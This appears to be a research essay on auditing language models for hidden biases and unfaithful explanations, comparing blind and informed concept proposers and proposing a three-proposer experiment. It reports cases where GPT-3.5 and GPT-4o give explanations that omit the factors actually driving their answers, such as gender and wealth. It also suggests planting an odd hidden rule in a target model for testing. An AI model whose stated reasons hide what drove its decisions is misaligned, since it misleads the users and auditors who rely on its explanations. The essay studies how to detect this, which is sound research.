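In their opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose the better-qualified of two candidates for a nursing job. It chose candidate A, a man, 26% of the time and candidate B, a woman, 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose A 70% of the time and B 30%. The effect of gender is therefore 0.70 log(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 log(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42, where zero would mean no effect. None of the 200 explanations cited gender.

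The faithfulness score is the correlation, across the concepts in a question, between each concept's effect and how often the explanations cite it. On 30 questions about social stereotypes, it averaged 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. The uncertainty ranges overlap too much to rank the models reliably.

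In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The rich man double-checks the oven temperature, the low-income man asks for help with measurements, and GPT-4o has to say which of them is generally incompetent. It almost always answered that it could not tell. In its explanations, it always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of only 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, GPT-4o frequently chose the man who asked for help. Matton and colleagues plausibly suggest that the mention of wealth had triggered the model's safety training. Earlier work on these questions had not reported this pattern, so a proposer that reads only the question can still find something new.

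A weakness of the design is that GPT-4o lists the concepts, writes the edits and judges which concepts the explanations cite, and is also one of the three target models. If it leaves a concept off the list and also omits it when explaining its own answer, the score doesn't fall, because the correlation covers only the listed concepts. The explanation then looks more faithful than it is.

GPT-4o was also bad at judging its own edits. When the researchers asked it to flag edits that made no sense, it rarely flagged any, and some of its flags were wrong, so they didn't use the flags. Arcuschin and colleagues divided these jobs among several models, which is better, although all the models came from OpenAI.

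### What a blind proposer misses

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline cannot find a bias that the proposer doesn't think of. Results vary between runs, so running it again can find biases that one run missed, but not those the proposer would never think of. In five runs on Gemma 3 12B's loan decisions, the pipeline found a gender bias every time, biases about English and formality four times, and a bias about minority ethnicity only twice.

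Physicists raise the same objection to blinding. Klein and Roodman quote a physicist whose team was looking for a rare particle decay. An earlier experiment had found that the decay could happen at most about one time in a million, so the team concentrated on reducing the background. Then another laboratory reported a rate about 100 times higher. The physicist changed one setting and found that the signal "could have been seen on the first day".

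A decision-blind proposer can miss a cause that seems irrelevant from the input alone. One model in the CHIVE experiments always chose the first television show on a list. A proposer might well suspect the order after seeing 30 such choices in a row, but would have little reason to after seeing only the list. Matton and colleagues' method would miss this cause by design, because it draws concepts only from the information in a question, not from how the question is arranged.

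Blinding also doesn't change the proposer's beliefs. Klein and Roodman stress that it removes only the influence of the experimenter's expectations about the result and doesn't correct errors in the method. Two language models trained on much the same text probably share many assumptions about lending. This could help, since a proposer swayed by formal English may guess that the target model is too. It could also lead both models to overlook the same things. Neither Arcuschin and colleagues nor Matton and colleagues measured this overlap. A proposer from another developer might reduce it, but an experienced loan officer would probably help more.

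The proposer can also often guess the decision from the application. If an application mentions two earlier defaults and heavy debts, the proposer can probably infer a refusal without seeing it. Suppose a lender refuses half of all applicants, so each decision carries one bit of information. If the proposer correctly guesses 90% of refusals and 90% of approvals, only about 0.47 bits per decision remain hidden.

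Because a proposer can guess the expected decisions, blinding mainly hides the surprising ones, which are also the most useful. A proposer might expect a lender to approve the 34-year-old who earns $92,000 and has no defaults. The refusal suggests that something else mattered, such as the size of the loan, but seeing it could also lead the proposer to invent a reason. Blinding removes both the clue and that risk. Researchers could measure how blind a proposer is by asking a fresh copy to predict the decisions from the same applications.

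### Error, coverage and expense

Whether blinding reduces errors depends on the test that follows. If researchers test every concept by editing new applications, and correct for the number of concepts tested, blinding adds almost no protection against chance findings. Blinding matters more when the test is weak or missing, as when an applicant reads an explanation of a single refusal, or when nobody can edit one concept without changing others.

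Some errors remain even with both remedies. A blind proposer can still suggest a concept that nearly restates the decision, and researchers can still attribute a decision to northern postcodes when it depended on income, unless they edit the applications to vary the two separately.

Coverage is the main argument for showing the proposer the decisions. Choosing concepts is like searching for new particles, which Roodman discusses in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*. These searches are hard to blind because nobody knows in advance where the signal will appear, but they may also be the most vulnerable to bias. For some other measurements that are hard to blind, Roodman suggests settling the method on part of the data and then applying it unchanged to the full dataset, which is close to a held-out test.

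What the proposer sees hardly affects the cost. Arcuschin and colleagues spent $5,043, of which only $1.19 went to proposing concepts and $3,512 went to getting the target models' decisions about edited inputs. At their average price per response, it would cost about 5 cents to get a target model's decisions on 30 applications for an informed proposer to see.

The number of concepts matters much more, because each one needs its own edits. Testing a concept on one target model cost $2.24 on average. If a blind proposer needed 100 concepts to cover what an informed one covered with 20, the cost would rise from about $45 to $224. The longer list would also need a stricter correction, but in the example with 2,000 pairs, this would raise the smallest effect that passes only from about 2.1 points to 2.5. A long list from a blind proposer is therefore affordable. A held-out test without edits is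 even cheaper, because the target model decides each new application only once.

Researchers can combine the two remedies by following the forensic examiners' example. They could first have a proposer list concepts from the applications alone and save that list. They could then show the proposer the decisions, let it add concepts marked "post-blind", and test both lists with the same edits. The proposer can then still use the clues in the surprising decisions, and researchers can see which concepts depended on seeing the decisions.

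In any case, the models that write and check the edits should not be shown the decisions, because they don't need them for those jobs. An editing model that is given the lender's refusal of an application might make the "large loan" version worse in other ways too.

### An experiment with three proposers

Arcuschin and colleagues' proposer never saw the decisions, while the investigator in CHIVE always saw the responses. The two projects also used different tasks, models and tests, so comparing their results can't show what difference seeing the output makes. A direct test would give the same model the same 30 loan applications in three versions: without the decisions, with the real decisions, and with those decisions shuffled at random among the applications but presented as real.

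Shuffling the decisions is better than reversing them all. If the target model refuses people with low incomes, reversed decisions would still separate low earners from high earners, so the proposer could find the right concept from false labels. Shuffling keeps the number of refusals the same but breaks their connection with income.

Each proposer would suggest exactly 20 concepts. The researchers would repeat this with 20 sets of applications, giving 400 concepts per group. They would pool the concepts, merge duplicates and remove any sign of which proposer suggested each one. Another model, also without access to the decisions, would write the edits, and the target model would decide pairs of new applications. If two proposers suggested the same concept, one test would count for both. At $2.24 per concept, testing all 1,200 would cost at most about $2,700.

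The main result would be the share of each group's concepts that change the target model's decisions. If that share were 10% for one group and 17% for another, 400 concepts per group would give roughly a four in five chance of detecting the difference. But concepts from the same list tend to resemble each other, so a study would need more than 400 per group to have the same chance.

| Result | Likely meaning |
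|---|---|
| Informed does better than blind | Real decisions help the proposer find causes |
| Falsely informed does worse than blind | False decisions lead the proposer away from real causes |
| All three do about equally well | The proposer relies mostly on general beliefs about lending |

The first two results could occur together. The researchers should also check how well the falsely informed proposer's concepts match the shuffled decisions it saw. If they match those decisions better than the blind proposer's concepts do, the falsely informed proposer fitted its concepts to decisions that had no basis in the applications. This comparison would measure rationalization directly, even if the edits later caught every bad concept.

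To measure coverage, the researchers would count how many of the real causes in the pooled list each proposer had found. They should run the experiment on at least two target models, one that follows ordinary lending rules and one with an odd rule planted by someone outside the team, such as refusing anyone whose application mentions an old car. A blind proposer may do well on the first model by relying on general beliefs about lending. Those beliefs would help little with the second, so any advantage from seeing the decisions should be easiest to detect there.
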